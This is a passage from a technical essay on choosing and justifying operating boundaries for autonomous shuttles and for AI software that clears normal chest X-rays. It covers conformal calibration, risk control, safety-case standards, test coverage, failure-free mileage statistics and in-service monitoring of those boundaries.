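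The larger limitation is that the budget covers only false exclusion. A threshold low enough to accept every condition would satisfy any budget, because it would never exclude a valid case. Reducing the budget from 0.1 to 0.001 lowers the threshold and admits more conditions, including dangerous ones, even though the smaller budget may sound more rigorous. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge this and leave false inclusion to other parts of their method. In the tests on artificial regions, the calibrated thresholds excluded between 93.6 and 99.8 percent of the points outside the regions. DLR could measure this only because it had drawn the regions itself and knew what was outside them.

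### A new city or season

Suppose a threshold rejects 5 percent of valid dry conditions and 55 percent of valid wet ones. In a city where 10 percent of valid conditions are wet, it rejects 10 percent overall, which is exactly the allowed rate. If the operator takes the same vehicle and threshold to a city where 40 percent are wet, the rate rises to 25 percent. The vehicle drives as well as before, but the mix of conditions no longer matches the calibration records.

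Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed how to correct for a known change of this kind by weighting the calibration records. Here each wet record would get a weight of 4 and each dry record a weight of 2/3, to match the new city's mixture. But the operator has to know that mixture, and if it snows in the new city and never snowed in the old one, there are no snow records to weight.

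*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès, 2021) instead adjusts the error level after every case. Applied to a boundary, the method would lower the threshold after each false exclusion and raise it slightly after each valid case that the system accepted. This keeps the long-run error rate near the budget however conditions change, though the rate can be far off for a while after a sudden change. Someone must also find out whether each excluded condition was valid, which they can't learn by keeping the shuttle in the garage.

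### Limiting a loss directly

To limit false inclusion, an analyst needs records of what went wrong. Conformal risk control works with any loss that lies between 0 and some maximum $B$. Suppose the system operates only when its score is above $\lambda$, and the loss for a trip is 1 if the system operates and fails, and 0 otherwise. With $n$ labelled trips, an average loss of $\hat R_n(\lambda)$ on them and a limit of $\alpha$, the method picks the lowest threshold that satisfies

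$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R_n(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

With 999 trips and a limit of 0.005, the chosen threshold is the lowest one that leaves no more than four failures inside the boundary. The calculation allows for the next trip being as bad as possible. If the limit is below 0.001, no threshold qualifies, even with no failures.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the conditions under which the expected loss on the next trip stays within the limit. The trips must be exchangeable, and raising the threshold must never increase the loss. Split-conformal calibration is the special case in which the loss is 1 for a wrong rejection.

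The limit applies to all trips on offer, including those the system declines. If the system in the example accepted only 100 of the 999 trips and failed on four, the failure rate would be 0.4 percent of trips on offer but 4 percent of trips made. Passengers presumably care about the second figure, and raising the threshold can make it worse. If the system accepted 50 trips under a stricter threshold and failed on three, there would be fewer failures, but they would be 6 percent of trips made.

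A loss that can rise in this way is called non-monotone, and the ordinary method fails on it. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), which introduced the method, shows by example that the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever limit the analyst chose. One repair is to replace each trip's loss at a given threshold with its worst loss at that threshold or any stricter one. This restores the guarantee but can make the boundary far too cautious unless the original loss was nearly monotone. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this repair with averaging the losses first and then making the average monotone. The second approach gives a lower risk curve but omits the correction for small samples.

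*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the original proof works because a monotone loss makes the choice of threshold stable, and stability is enough to control the risk. Stable means, roughly, that adding or removing one case from the data does little harm. Other stable ways of choosing a threshold therefore control the risk too. This is useful for limiting the failure rate among accepted trips, but allowing more kinds of loss does not make a threshold from one city valid in another.

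*Learn then Test* (2021) avoids the monotonicity condition by testing thresholds one by one. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) sets out the steps:

1. List the candidate thresholds, and choose a risk limit $\alpha$ and a tolerance $\delta$.
2. For each candidate, assume that its true risk is at least $\alpha$.
3. Compute the average loss $\hat Q$ on $m$ labelled cases, and from it a p-value, which bounds the chance of seeing a loss this low if the assumption were true. The simplest version is $e^{-2m(\alpha - \hat Q)^2}$ when $\hat Q$ is below $\alpha$, and 1 otherwise.
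4. Keep the candidates with sufficiently small p-values, after correcting for the number of tests.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every threshold that passes screening has a risk below the limit. This guarantee is stronger than one that holds only on average over calibration sets. The operator can choose any of these thresholds, such as the one that allows the most service.

The amount of data needed depends heavily on how the p-value is calculated. For a limit of 1 percent and a tolerance of 5 percent, the simple formula requires about 15,000 cases without a failure to approve a single threshold. An exact binomial test, which works when each case either fails or doesn't, requires 299. With ten candidate thresholds, the simplest correction divides the tolerance by ten, and the binomial test then requires 528.

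Both methods need labelled cases from beyond the boundary that is eventually chosen, because without them nobody can tell how a looser threshold would have performed. For vehicles, these cases come from the supervised trials and simulations described earlier, which have gaps. Both methods also assume that the labelled cases represent future ones, so a new season can invalidate their limits on dangerous errors as easily as it can invalidate a false-exclusion budget.

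### Fixing the sensitivity first: chest X-rays

Hospitals are in a better position to choose a threshold than vehicle operators, because diseased lungs are much more common than crashes. Several companies sell software that scores chest X-rays for signs of abnormality. In autonomous reporting, the software issues the final report on X-rays it classifies as normal, and radiologists read the rest. A false inclusion is an abnormal X-ray that the software clears, and a false exclusion is a normal one that it sends to a radiologist.

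Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, argue that sensitivity, the share of abnormal X-rays that the software catches, should take priority. A hospital following this advice might require the software to catch 99 percent of them. An analyst then scores a set of X-rays that radiologists have labelled abnormal and puts the threshold where only 1 percent of them score lower. The share of normal X-rays below the threshold determines how much work the software saves. Split-conformal calibration uses almost the same ranking procedure, but here the analyst ranks the abnormal cases, so the 1 percent limit applies to missed abnormal X-rays, the dangerous error.

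In *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024), Louis Plesner's group in Copenhagen tried several thresholds on X-rays of 1,961 patients at four Danish hospitals. Two radiologists had labelled 1,231 of the X-rays remarkable and 730 unremarkable, meaning normal or with only minor findings from an agreed list. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

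| Sensitivity | Unremarkable X-rays cleared | Remarkable X-rays missed | Share of all X-rays cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 (24.5%) | about 1 | 9% |
| 99.0% | 344 (47.1%) | about 12 | 18% |
| 98.0% | 385 (52.7%) | about 25 | 21% |

Going from 99.9 to 99 percent spares radiologists about 176 readings but adds 11 misses. Going on to 98 percent spares only about 53 more readings and adds another 12 misses, which looks like a poor trade-off. The figures in the top row could easily change, because they depend on roughly one missed X-ray.

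The definition of normal also matters. An earlier study, *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023), counted an X-ray as normal only if it showed no abnormality. At a sensitivity of 99.1 percent, the software cleared 120 of 429 normal X-rays, which was 7.8 percent of all X-rays in the study. Both studies used Danish hospital X-rays from January 2020, so the stricter definition probably explains part of the difference.

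A threshold that suits one use can be wrong for another. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload* tested one program on 1,670 Dutch X-rays. At the vendor's recommended threshold, the program marked 753 as normal, but 311 of them were abnormal by the reference standard. At a more conservative threshold, it marked 314 as normal, 60 of them abnormal. The recommended threshold might be acceptable for sorting a radiologist's reading list, but if the program reported X-rays without a radiologist, it would miss about a quarter of the abnormal ones.

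Summaries of this research need careful reading. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 11 studies and gives the share of X-rays sorted autonomously as 15.0 to 99.8 percent. These percentages have different denominators. The 28.0 percent listed for Plesner's 2023 study, for example, is the share of normal X-rays cleared, rather than of all X-rays. The 99.8 percent comes from an Indian study in which only 0.3 percent of the X-rays were abnormal, and the software missed a third of those. The reviewers conclude that such systems are ready for clinical practice, based partly on their own study of 575,549 Russian screening X-rays. Their table for that study shows no false alarms and 45 percent of the X-rays as abnormal, although they put the usual prevalence at 1 to 20 percent. They may have counted every X-ray that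 the software did not clear as abnormal.

A trial in ordinary hospital conditions gave less encouraging results. *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial program on 63,083 X-rays at five British hospital sites over 12 months, without affecting care. Sensitivity was 97 percent, and the program classed 12,422 X-rays (20 percent) as normal. Experts reviewed the cases where the program and radiologists disagreed, and found 31 clinically significant misses. The paper reports this as 0.05 percent of all X-rays, or about 1 in 2,000. As a share of the X-rays classed as normal, it is 0.25 percent, or about 1 in 400, which is closer to the risk for a patient whose report comes from the software alone.

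### Where software already reports alone

ChestLink, a program from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification for autonomous reporting in 2022, according to Sectra's web page *Oxipit*. Sectra, a Swedish firm, completed its purchase of Oxipit in April 2026. Oxipit claims that at one clinic its software reports up to 80 percent of routine healthy X-rays without a radiologist. This vendor figure covers only healthy X-rays and is well above the shares in the Danish studies.

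Elsewhere, a radiologist usually still reads every X-ray. In a Norwegian pilot that Oxipit announced in June 2025, ChestLink writes preliminary reports for radiologists, and the hospital trust describes use without review as a future goal. *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* describes a Singapore clinic where, since January 2025, doctors may act on X-rays that AI software classifies as normal without waiting for the radiologist's report, which follows by the next day. Nash and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that British law prohibits autonomous reporting because a human operator must sign the final report.

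In an informal poll by the Radiological Society of North America at its 2025 meeting, 68.4 percent of respondents agreed that current models are not good enough to interpret chest X-rays entirely on their own.

### Costs, budgets and losses

A hospital that fixes a sensitivity implicitly weighs missed findings against extra readings, even if it never discusses the trade-off. On the Danish figures, choosing 98 percent over 99 means about 12 more missed findings and about 53 fewer readings, so a hospital that prefers 98 percent treats a missed finding as no worse than four or five extra readings. Few hospitals would probably endorse that if asked directly. A good check on any threshold is to work out the trade-off it implies and ask whether the people responsible accept it.

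The choice of loss can change how the same software compares with radiologists. When Plesner's group set the threshold so that the software had the same sensitivity as the original radiology reports, 87.2 percent, each missed 158 X-rays. If every miss counts as 1, they are equally good. But 27 of the software's misses were critical, against 14 for the reports. If a critical miss counts as 100, a clinically significant one as 10 and an insignificant one as 1, the software's total loss is 3,290 and the reports' is 1,940. Plesner suggests in RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024) that radiologists make less serious mistakes because they take the patient's situation into account. The software needed a sensitivity of 95.4 percent for its rate of critical misses to be as low as the reports'.

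Engineers also have to choose the error budget before they see the data. If they try several budgets and keep the one whose region looks right, the calibration guarantee no longer applies as stated. They would then need fresh records or a correction like the one in Learn then Test.

Nash and colleagues want professional consensus or regulatory guidance to settle what counts as a normal X-ray before hospitals deploy the software. That seems right, because a hospital that chooses its definition afterwards can pick the one that clears the most X-rays.

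## Arguing that the boundary is safe

Whoever sets a boundary also has to convince outsiders, such as regulators, insurers and the cities whose streets the vehicles use, that it is safe. In a safety case, the developer states a claim, gives reasons for it and attaches evidence to each reason. A critic can then challenge one step without disputing the rest.

The safety claim for an operating regime is that the system is acceptably safe in every condition inside the boundary. The reasons supporting this claim depend on whether the boundary was specified by experts or learned.

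### Two arguments side by side

| | Expert-specified boundary | Learned boundary |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim** | The shuttle is acceptably safe within its written limits | The shuttle is acceptably safe within the region fitted to its log |
| **Reasons** | Engineers identified the hazards. Each limit follows from a hazard. Tests cover the region. The shuttle detects when it leaves. | The log represents the conditions of service. The fitting method is sound. The threshold is justified. Future conditions will resemble past ones. |
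| **Evidence** | A reviewed hazard analysis, calculations and braking tests, test results from all parts of the region, trials of the rain gauge | Weather and traffic data to compare with the log, tests of the method on known regions, calibration on held-out records, comparisons of new records with old ones |
| **Weakest step** | Nobody can show that the list of hazards is complete | Nobody can show in advance that conditions will stay the same |

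When the safety argument relies on limits set by experts, tests can't make up for a forgotten hazard, because testers usually work from the same list of parameters as the engineers who set the limits. If nobody thought of a cyclist riding towards the shuttle, the tests won't include one. It is also hard to detect promptly when the shuttle has left its operating limits. If its rain gauge averages over five minutes, the shuttle could drive its whole one-mile loop in a cloudburst before the reading crosses the limit.

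If the region was fitted only to recorded conditions, the learned argument also lacks the claim that the shuttle drove safely in those conditions. Someone has to add that claim and support it with outcomes.

The assumption that the future will resemble the past (in statistics, exchangeability) is weak because evidence against it arrives late. Comparing this winter's records with last winter's reveals a change only after the shuttle has driven in the new conditions. The expert's argument depends less on this assumption. A stopping distance calculated for a wet road in Michigan also holds on an equally wet road in Texas, however often it rains there.

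### What the standards require

UL 4600 is a standard for autonomous products that the American safety organisation UL first published in 2020. It requires developers to write a safety case and have someone independent assess it. It lists many topics that the case must address, including the definition of the ODD and what the vehicle does when it leaves the ODD. It doesn't prescribe a technology, a test distance or an acceptable crash rate, so a developer could in principle defend either an expert-specified or a learned boundary under it.

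The University of York publishes two guides to building such arguments. The first, Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE), covers the whole system in eight stages. Developers describe the operating context, identify hazardous scenarios, define a concept for operating safely, derive safety requirements, check the design against them, deal with hazardous failures, plan for operation outside the intended context and verify the result. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024), which builds on SACE to assess trains at the concept stage, describes SACE as a method for "complex but known design domains". That description fits expert-specified boundaries better than learned ones, which engineers mostly use where they don't know the domain well.

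York's other guide, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), covers a single machine-learning component. Its six stages are scoping, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. In the data stage, developers must show that their data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. A learned boundary needs much the same evidence. But AMLAS starts from safety requirements already derived from the system's hazards, and a log of trips can't supply those requirements.

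EASA sets a list of objectives and suggests ways to meet each one. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) noted that the agency's machine-learning guidance at the time did not explicitly mention assurance cases, the broader category that includes safety cases. Under Issue 02 of that guidance (March 2024), applicants define the parameters of the ODD and trace them to the operational domain of the whole system. Specialists then review the parameters, ranges and dependencies for correctness and completeness. Applicants also divide their data into training, validation and test sets, and in safety-related applications the test set should share no data points with the other two.

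EASA also asks for generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a model can do in service than it did in development. One classical bound on this gap $G$ uses the number of training examples $N$, the accepted chance $\delta$ that the bound is wrong, and the model family's flexibility $d$, known as its VC dimension:

$$G < \sqrt{\frac{d \ln(2N/d) + \ln(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

With $d$ = 100,000 and a million examples, the bound is 0.55, so the error rate in service could be 55 percentage points higher than in training. Lowering the bound to one percentage point would take about 12 billion examples. EASA concedes that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks and points to bounds from the testing phase instead.

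Christensen and colleagues list eleven objectives from Issue 02 that a region fitted by their kernel method, autoSAFE, could support. They claim "potential contributions to an assurance case", not compliance.

| Objective | Proposed Issue 03 | What the fitted region can contribute | What still has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| DA-03: define the ODD's parameters | SURK-DA-03 | An explicit boundary that includes relations between parameters | Tracing of records to the operational domain |
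| DA-04: set data quality requirements | SU-DA-04 | Areas of low affinity, which reveal gaps in the data | Other aspects of data quality |
| DA-07: validate the requirements | SURK-DA-07 | A measure of disagreement with an independent ODD | Review by specialists |
| DM-07: verify the data | SU-DM-06 | A reproducible derivation | Tracing of data to their sources |
| DM-08: confirm that the ODD and datasets are appropriate | SURK-DA-12, SU-DA-13 | Precision and recall against an independent ODD | The independent ODD |
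| LM-07-SL: justify the model family and show reproducible training | S-LM-04, SU-LM-05 | A fixed kernel family and a reproducible fit | Evidence about training the network |
| LM-11: analyse the stability of learning | SU-LM-05 | A fit without random steps | Stability under wrong labels or changed conditions |
| LM-12: verify the stability of the trained model | SU-LM-12 | Help in choosing test cases near the boundary | The tests themselves |
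| SA-02: decide what data to record in service | CRA-02 | Inputs and affinities worth recording | Storage, and detection of changed conditions |
| SA-03: set metrics and thresholds for monitoring | CRA-03 | A score and a threshold | Safety targets and evaluation periods |
| EXP-19: warn users of unsafe conditions | EXP-04, SA-05/RA-10 | An input to a warning function | Knowledge of which conditions are unsafe |

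DM-08 matters most here because it concerns whether the ODD is appropriate at all. A fitted region helps answer that question only if it can be compared with an independently specified ODD, which usually comes from a group of experts. LM-07-SL and LM-11 match less closely because EASA wrote those objectives about training a network, whereas DLR's evidence concerns the program that fits the region. None of the eleven contributions shows that the system performs well inside the region.

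In its paper for the Asian and Pacific authorities, EASA says an AI-based tool may need no qualification (formal approval of the tool itself) if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in safety-related work without such a check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. This principle may bear on programs like autoSAFE. If it applies to fitted boundaries, a team that uses a boundary to prompt an expert review would face much lighter demands than a team that puts the boundary straight into service.

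All eleven objectives have counterparts in Proposed Issue 03, so the mapping seems to apply to the revision too, although the text could still change. EASA has proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the European Union's AI Act. Until such rules take effect, applicants have to work with guidance that EASA describes as not yet definitive.

### Covering the region with tests

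Tests cover an ODD if they reach every part of it that matters. The simplest way to measure coverage is to divide each parameter into levels and count how many combinations of levels, or cells, contain at least one test. With five levels of rain, three of light, four of speed and four of traffic, the shuttle's ODD has 240 cells. EASA suggests the same kind of grid for checking whether a dataset is complete, but adds that in most cases the assessment also requires extensive expert judgement.

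Grids soon become impractical. The operational domain of PYCASX has 37 rows, so even three levels per row would give more than $10^{17}$ cells. Testers often settle for combinatorial testing, in which every pair of values occurs together in at least one test. PYCASX would have 5,994 such pairs, but each test covers 666 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen tests would be enough to cover them all. These tests could still miss a failure that needs three conditions together, such as rain, low sun and a cyclist.

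Coverage measures where the system was tested, but gives little information about how often it fails. If the shuttle passed one test in each of its 240 cells, coverage would be complete, but a shuttle that fails one test in 100 on average would still have a 9 percent chance of passing all 240.

In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Hans-Werner Wiesbrock argues that tests must also be representative, with each condition appearing as often as it does in service. He gives the example of a program that recognises 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. A tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94 percent, and one with 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86 percent. In Germany, which has about four cats for every three dogs, a representative test would measure 90.7 percent.

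Wiesbrock's remedy is to attach a probability to every cell of the ODD. There are too many cells to do this by hand, so engineers specify how often each value occurs by itself and how the values depend on each other, for instance that fewer pedestrians are out on rainy days, and an algorithm computes the joint probabilities. Testers can then draw random test cases from the model or reweight the results of tests they already have. Wiesbrock demonstrates the modelling on automatic trains and reports that even rough models did significantly better than combinatorial selection in his earlier experiments.

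EASA likewise asks for representative data and suggests standard statistical tests for single parameters such as altitude or time of day. Testing parameters one at a time can miss gaps in their combinations. For example, a dataset could contain the right shares of wet trips and night trips but no trips on wet nights. Wiesbrock's model would include wet nights, with a probability that depends on the engineers' assumptions about rain and darkness.

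Reweighting corrects the proportions, but it can't replace missing evidence. Suppose heavy rain accounts for 1 percent of the shuttle's trips, and testers record ten failures in 500 tests in heavy rain and none in 500 tests in other conditions. The reweighted failure rate is 0.02 percent. But 500 tests without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of 0.5 percent on the other 99 percent of trips, so the overall rate could be about 25 times higher. Targeted tests are useful for finding weaknesses, and a large representative set is useful for estimating the rate.

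Wiesbrock's criterion for cell size is to keep dividing until the failure rate is probably the same throughout each cell, though he admits that engineers can hardly do this systematically with realistic resources. They would have to know where the failure rate changes, which is much of what the tests are meant to find out. For example, a corner that floods in light rain would go unnoticed in a cell labelled "light rain" unless a test happened to include it.

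### What a record without failures proves

If each trip has an independent probability $p$ of failure, the chance of $n$ trips without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, which gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

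Statisticians call this the rule of three. It explains why an operator needs about 60,000 trips without a failure to show a rate below one in 20,000. (The limits on takeover rates given earlier used 3.7 instead of 3 because they came from two-sided intervals.)

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this arithmetic to fatal crashes in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which driverless cars would have to cover without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years. Waymo's commercial fleet, discussed in the next section, is much larger than the hundred cars assumed in 2016, but the required distance is the same for any fleet compared against the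 same death rate.

A test that allows no failures is also hard on good systems. A fleet with half the human death rate would get through 275 million miles without a death only 22 percent of the time. Wiesbrock gives a standard formula for limiting both kinds of mistake. Let $p_0$ be the highest acceptable failure rate, $p$ the rate the developers expect, $\alpha$ the chance of rejecting a system with rate $p$, and $\beta$ the chance of accepting one with rate $p_0$. If both rates are small, the number of tests needed is about

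$$n \approx \left(\frac{a\sqrt{p} + b\sqrt{p_0}}{p_0 - p}\right)^2$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the values below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $1-\alpha$ and $1-\beta$. If $p$ is half of $p_0$ and both chances are 5 percent, $n$ is about $31.5/p_0$. For Kalra and Paddock's death rate that comes to 2.9 billion miles, more than ten times the distance in the simpler test.

A fleet can also have a low average failure rate and still be dangerous in one condition. Suppose it drives 3 million km without a failure. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1 failure per million km on its average rate. If the distance was divided equally among 20 conditions, the fleet drove only 150,000 km in each, and the limit for any one condition is 20 failures per million km. The true rate could be 20 per million km in one condition, such as wet nights, and zero in the others, and the average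 over the whole ODD would still be 1 per million km.

If the operator wants to make all 20 claims at once with 95 percent confidence, the usual correction divides the permitted 5 percent error by 20. The limit for each condition then rises to

$$\frac{-\ln(0.05/20)}{150{,}000 \text{ km}} \approx 40 \text{ per million km}$$

This correction is stricter than necessary when there have been no failures. If any single condition had a failure rate above 20 per million km, the whole fleet would have had less than a 5 percent chance of finishing without a failure, so the pooled record supports a limit of 20 in every condition at once. But a failure in any condition would raise the pooled limit for all of them, to 42 after two failures. With separate tests, a failure on a wet night would leave the limit for dry days at 40. The operator has to choose between the two methods before seeing the results.

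Neither method brings the limits near 1 failure per million km. Reaching that limit would take 3 million km without a failure in each condition, or 60 million km in all. The stricter correction would double the total to 120 million km.

Wiesbrock gives an example in which this matters for fairness as well as safety. A train may fail to detect a person on the track in at most one case in 100 million. It fails to detect light-skinned people once in 10 billion cases and dark-skinned people once in 50 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average failure rate is almost exactly at the limit, although the rate for dark-skinned people is 200 times the rate for light-skinned people. He therefore requires the limit to hold for each group separately. By the rule of three, each group then needs about 300 million test cases without a failure, which in practice requires simulation.

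### Starting from prior evidence

These calculations assume no knowledge of a system before its first trip, but a developer usually knows a good deal from the design, simulation, component tests and earlier versions. Bayesian inference can combine this knowledge with the driving record. However, it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and few experts could defend such a distribution in detail.

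Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less of an expert, who states only a confidence $\theta$ that the failure rate is at most some low value $\varepsilon$. The analyst then uses the prior distribution that gives the least favourable conclusion among all those that fit this statement.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues laid the groundwork in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011). They considered an engineer who is 99 percent confident that a system fails less than once in 100,000 demands, but claims only a failure probability of one in 1,000. Before any testing, this claim isn't cautious enough. There is a 1 percent chance that the engineer is wrong, and the system might then fail every time, which would make the expected failure probability about one in 100. But a system that always fails would fail its first test.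 Even in the worst case, four successful demands are enough to bring the expected probability below one in 1,000.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues applied the method to driverless cars in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019). Let $p^*$ be the highest acceptable rate and $c$ the confidence the analyst wants. After a failure-free record, the least favourable prior puts probability $\theta$ exactly at $\varepsilon$ and the rest just above $p^*$, where the system is unacceptable but hardest to tell from an acceptable one. The distance required is then

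$$n = \frac{1}{p^* - \varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{c\,(1-\theta)}{(1-c)\,\theta}$$

For Kalra and Paddock's death rate, a target confidence of 95 percent and an $\varepsilon$ one hundred times lower than $p^*$, the formula gives these distances:

| Prior confidence that the cars are 100 times safer than required | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
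| 95% | 0 |

An expert's 90 percent confidence that the cars are 100 times safer than required therefore reduces the distance by three quarters, while 50 percent confidence barely reduces it. The distance also depends on the claimed margin. If the expert is 90 percent confident only that the cars are twice as safe as required, the distance is 137 million miles.

The obvious objection is that the prior again relies on expert judgement. Raising the expert's confidence from 90 to 95 percent replaces 69 million miles of driving, and no test can show whether an expert who says 95 percent is justified or should have said 90. Weighting experts by performance, as described earlier, would help only a little, because the test questions would have to concern failure rates as low as this one, and hardly anybody knows such rates.

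A 2018 paper lists confirmation bias and poor treatment of confidence among the criticisms of safety cases. Stating the prior helps with the treatment of confidence, because a regulator can recalculate the distance with a lower $\theta$. It doesn't reduce confirmation bias if the developer's own staff supply the number.

After even one death, the least favourable prior places the expert's confidence near a failure rate of zero, where a death would be almost impossible, so the prior no longer supports the argument for safety. Zhao and colleagues therefore also ask experts for a lowest credible failure rate, which the experts must then defend.

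### After a change of software or boundary

Vehicle developers update their software long before they could drive 275 million miles with any one version. Strictly, a failure-free record applies only to the version that produced it. How much of the evidence still applies after an update depends on which arguments in the safety case rely on the part that changed.

When the system changes, the effect on an expert-specified limit is fairly easy to trace. In the rain calculation for the conductorless shuttle, the software needed one second to confirm a detection before braking. If an update raises the delay to 1.5 seconds, the braking tests and sensor measurements remain valid, and the engineers only have to repeat the arithmetic. The rain limit for the oncoming cyclist falls from 3.3 to 0.4 mm an hour. A boundary fitted to takeovers can't be recalculated this way, because the takeover rate combines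 the effects of sensors, brakes, software and supervisors in one number. The operator has to collect new records or replay old ones through the new software.

Developers usually argue that the new version is at least as good as the old one. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues warned in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-Based System Is Replaced by a Thought-to-Be-Better One* (2020) that informal versions of this argument can be too optimistic. As a rough illustration, suppose an analyst is 95 percent sure that the old version fails at most once per million km, and 90 percent sure that the update made nothing worse. In the worst case the two doubts add up, leaving 85 percent confidence that the new version meets the same limit. After five such updates without new evidence, the worst-case confidence is 45 percent.

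Narrowing the boundary removes exposure as well as conditions, because the km driven in the dropped conditions no longer count as evidence. If the fleet with 3 million failure-free km gives up five of its 20 conditions, 2.25 million km of evidence remain, and the upper limit on the average failure rate rises from 1 to 1.33 per million km. The true rate may well have fallen if the operator dropped the riskiest conditions, but the operator can't establish that from the record alone.

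Narrowing the boundary after failures is more likely to mislead. Suppose the true rate is 10 failures per million km in all 20 conditions. After 150,000 km in each, a condition has a 22 percent chance of showing no failures, so about four or five will show none by chance. An operator who keeps only those and applies the rule of three to their combined records will claim an upper limit of 4 or 5 per million km, half the true rate or less. Driving again in the remaining conditions and counting only the new distance avoids this error. EASA's separation of test data from training data guards against the same mistake, and it should also apply to the records used to fit a boundary.

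Widening the boundary adds conditions in which the system has no record. The old evidence helps only if someone can argue that the system will behave in the new conditions as it did in the old ones. Stopping distances may hold in a new district with the same road surface, but a detection rate measured on empty suburban streets probably won't in a crowded market.

A boundary that refits itself in service would change faster than anyone could gather evidence for it. Under Issue 02, EASA does not accept systems that continue to learn in operation, and applicants must confirm that theirs cannot. The guidance does not discuss self-adjusting boundaries, but the same concern applies to them. An operator can avoid this problem by refitting offline and releasing each new boundary as a numbered version with its own tests. DLR's method suits this process well because the same records always produce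 the same region.

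## Monitoring, narrowing and widening the boundary in service

A numbered release of the boundary protects people only if the vehicle can detect, while driving, that it is about to cross that boundary. On the Michigan shuttle, the conductor did this by watching the wipers. Without a conductor, software has to do this on every trip, and the operator has to keep checking whether the boundary is still in the right place.

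### From measurement to a safe stop

An automated monitor repeats roughly these steps for as long as the vehicle is moving:

1. Measure every parameter in the ODD, or look it up in a map, a forecast or a message.
2. Compare the values with the boundary, including any relations between parameters.
3. Warn the passengers or a remote operator when the margin gets small.
4. Degrade, which means changing the vehicle's behaviour so that it is back inside the boundary, usually by slowing down.
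5. If no degraded mode is enough, bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition.

Degrading can save a lot of service. Under the assumptions of the earlier rain calculation, including the cyclist riding towards the shuttle, the limit rises quickly as the shuttle slows:

| Speed | Sensing range needed | Rain limit |
|---|---|---|
| 12 mph | 34.0 m | 3.3 mm/h |
| 8 mph | 23.7 m | 10.5 mm/h |
| 4 mph | 15.1 m | 19.5 mm/h |

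A shuttle that stopped whenever rainfall exceeded 3.3 mm an hour would give up trips it could have finished at 8 miles per hour.

The monitor also has to act before the vehicle reaches the limit, because measuring and reacting both take time. Let $e$ be the largest error of the rain gauge, $g$ the fastest rate at which rain intensifies, $t_m$ the delay in the measurement and $t_s$ the time the shuttle needs to reach the safer state. It should then act at

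$$r_{\text{act}} = r_{\max} - e - g\,(t_m + t_s)$$

Suppose the gauge can be wrong by 0.5 mm an hour and lags by one minute, and the rain can intensify by 2 mm an hour every minute. Slowing from 12 to 8 miles per hour takes only seconds, so the shuttle should slow down when the gauge reads 3.3 − 0.5 − 2.0 = 0.8 mm an hour. With a gauge that lags by only 15 seconds, it could wait until 2.3 mm an hour. If the shuttle is already at 8 miles per hour and needs a minute to reach the next place to pull in, it should head there at 6.0 mm an hour, well below the 10.5 in the table. A slow sensor therefore produces false exclusions even when the boundary is right.

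Rain that hovers around 0.8 mm an hour would make the shuttle speed up and slow down repeatedly. Engineers usually prevent this by setting a lower rainfall threshold for returning to full speed, or by having the shuttle wait until the rain has stayed light for several minutes.

Stopping is not always safe. A car that stops in a freeway lane may cause a crash, and one that stops in rising water may float away. Somebody therefore has to check that the vehicle can reach a safe stopping place from every part of its operating regime within the time the monitor allows.

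### Limits the vehicle cannot check

A vehicle can't enforce a limit on something it can neither sense nor look up. For example, the rain calculation assumed good tyres, but the shuttle has no sensor for tread depth. The operator can enforce that assumption by inspecting the tyres and setting the software to block trips when the last inspection is too old.

Operators often replace a condition that is hard to sense with one that is easy to look up. They can't measure the depth of water on every road, so they check the weather forecast and a map of low-lying roads. This substitute excludes many roads that turn out to be dry, and it misses roads that flood because of a blocked drain.

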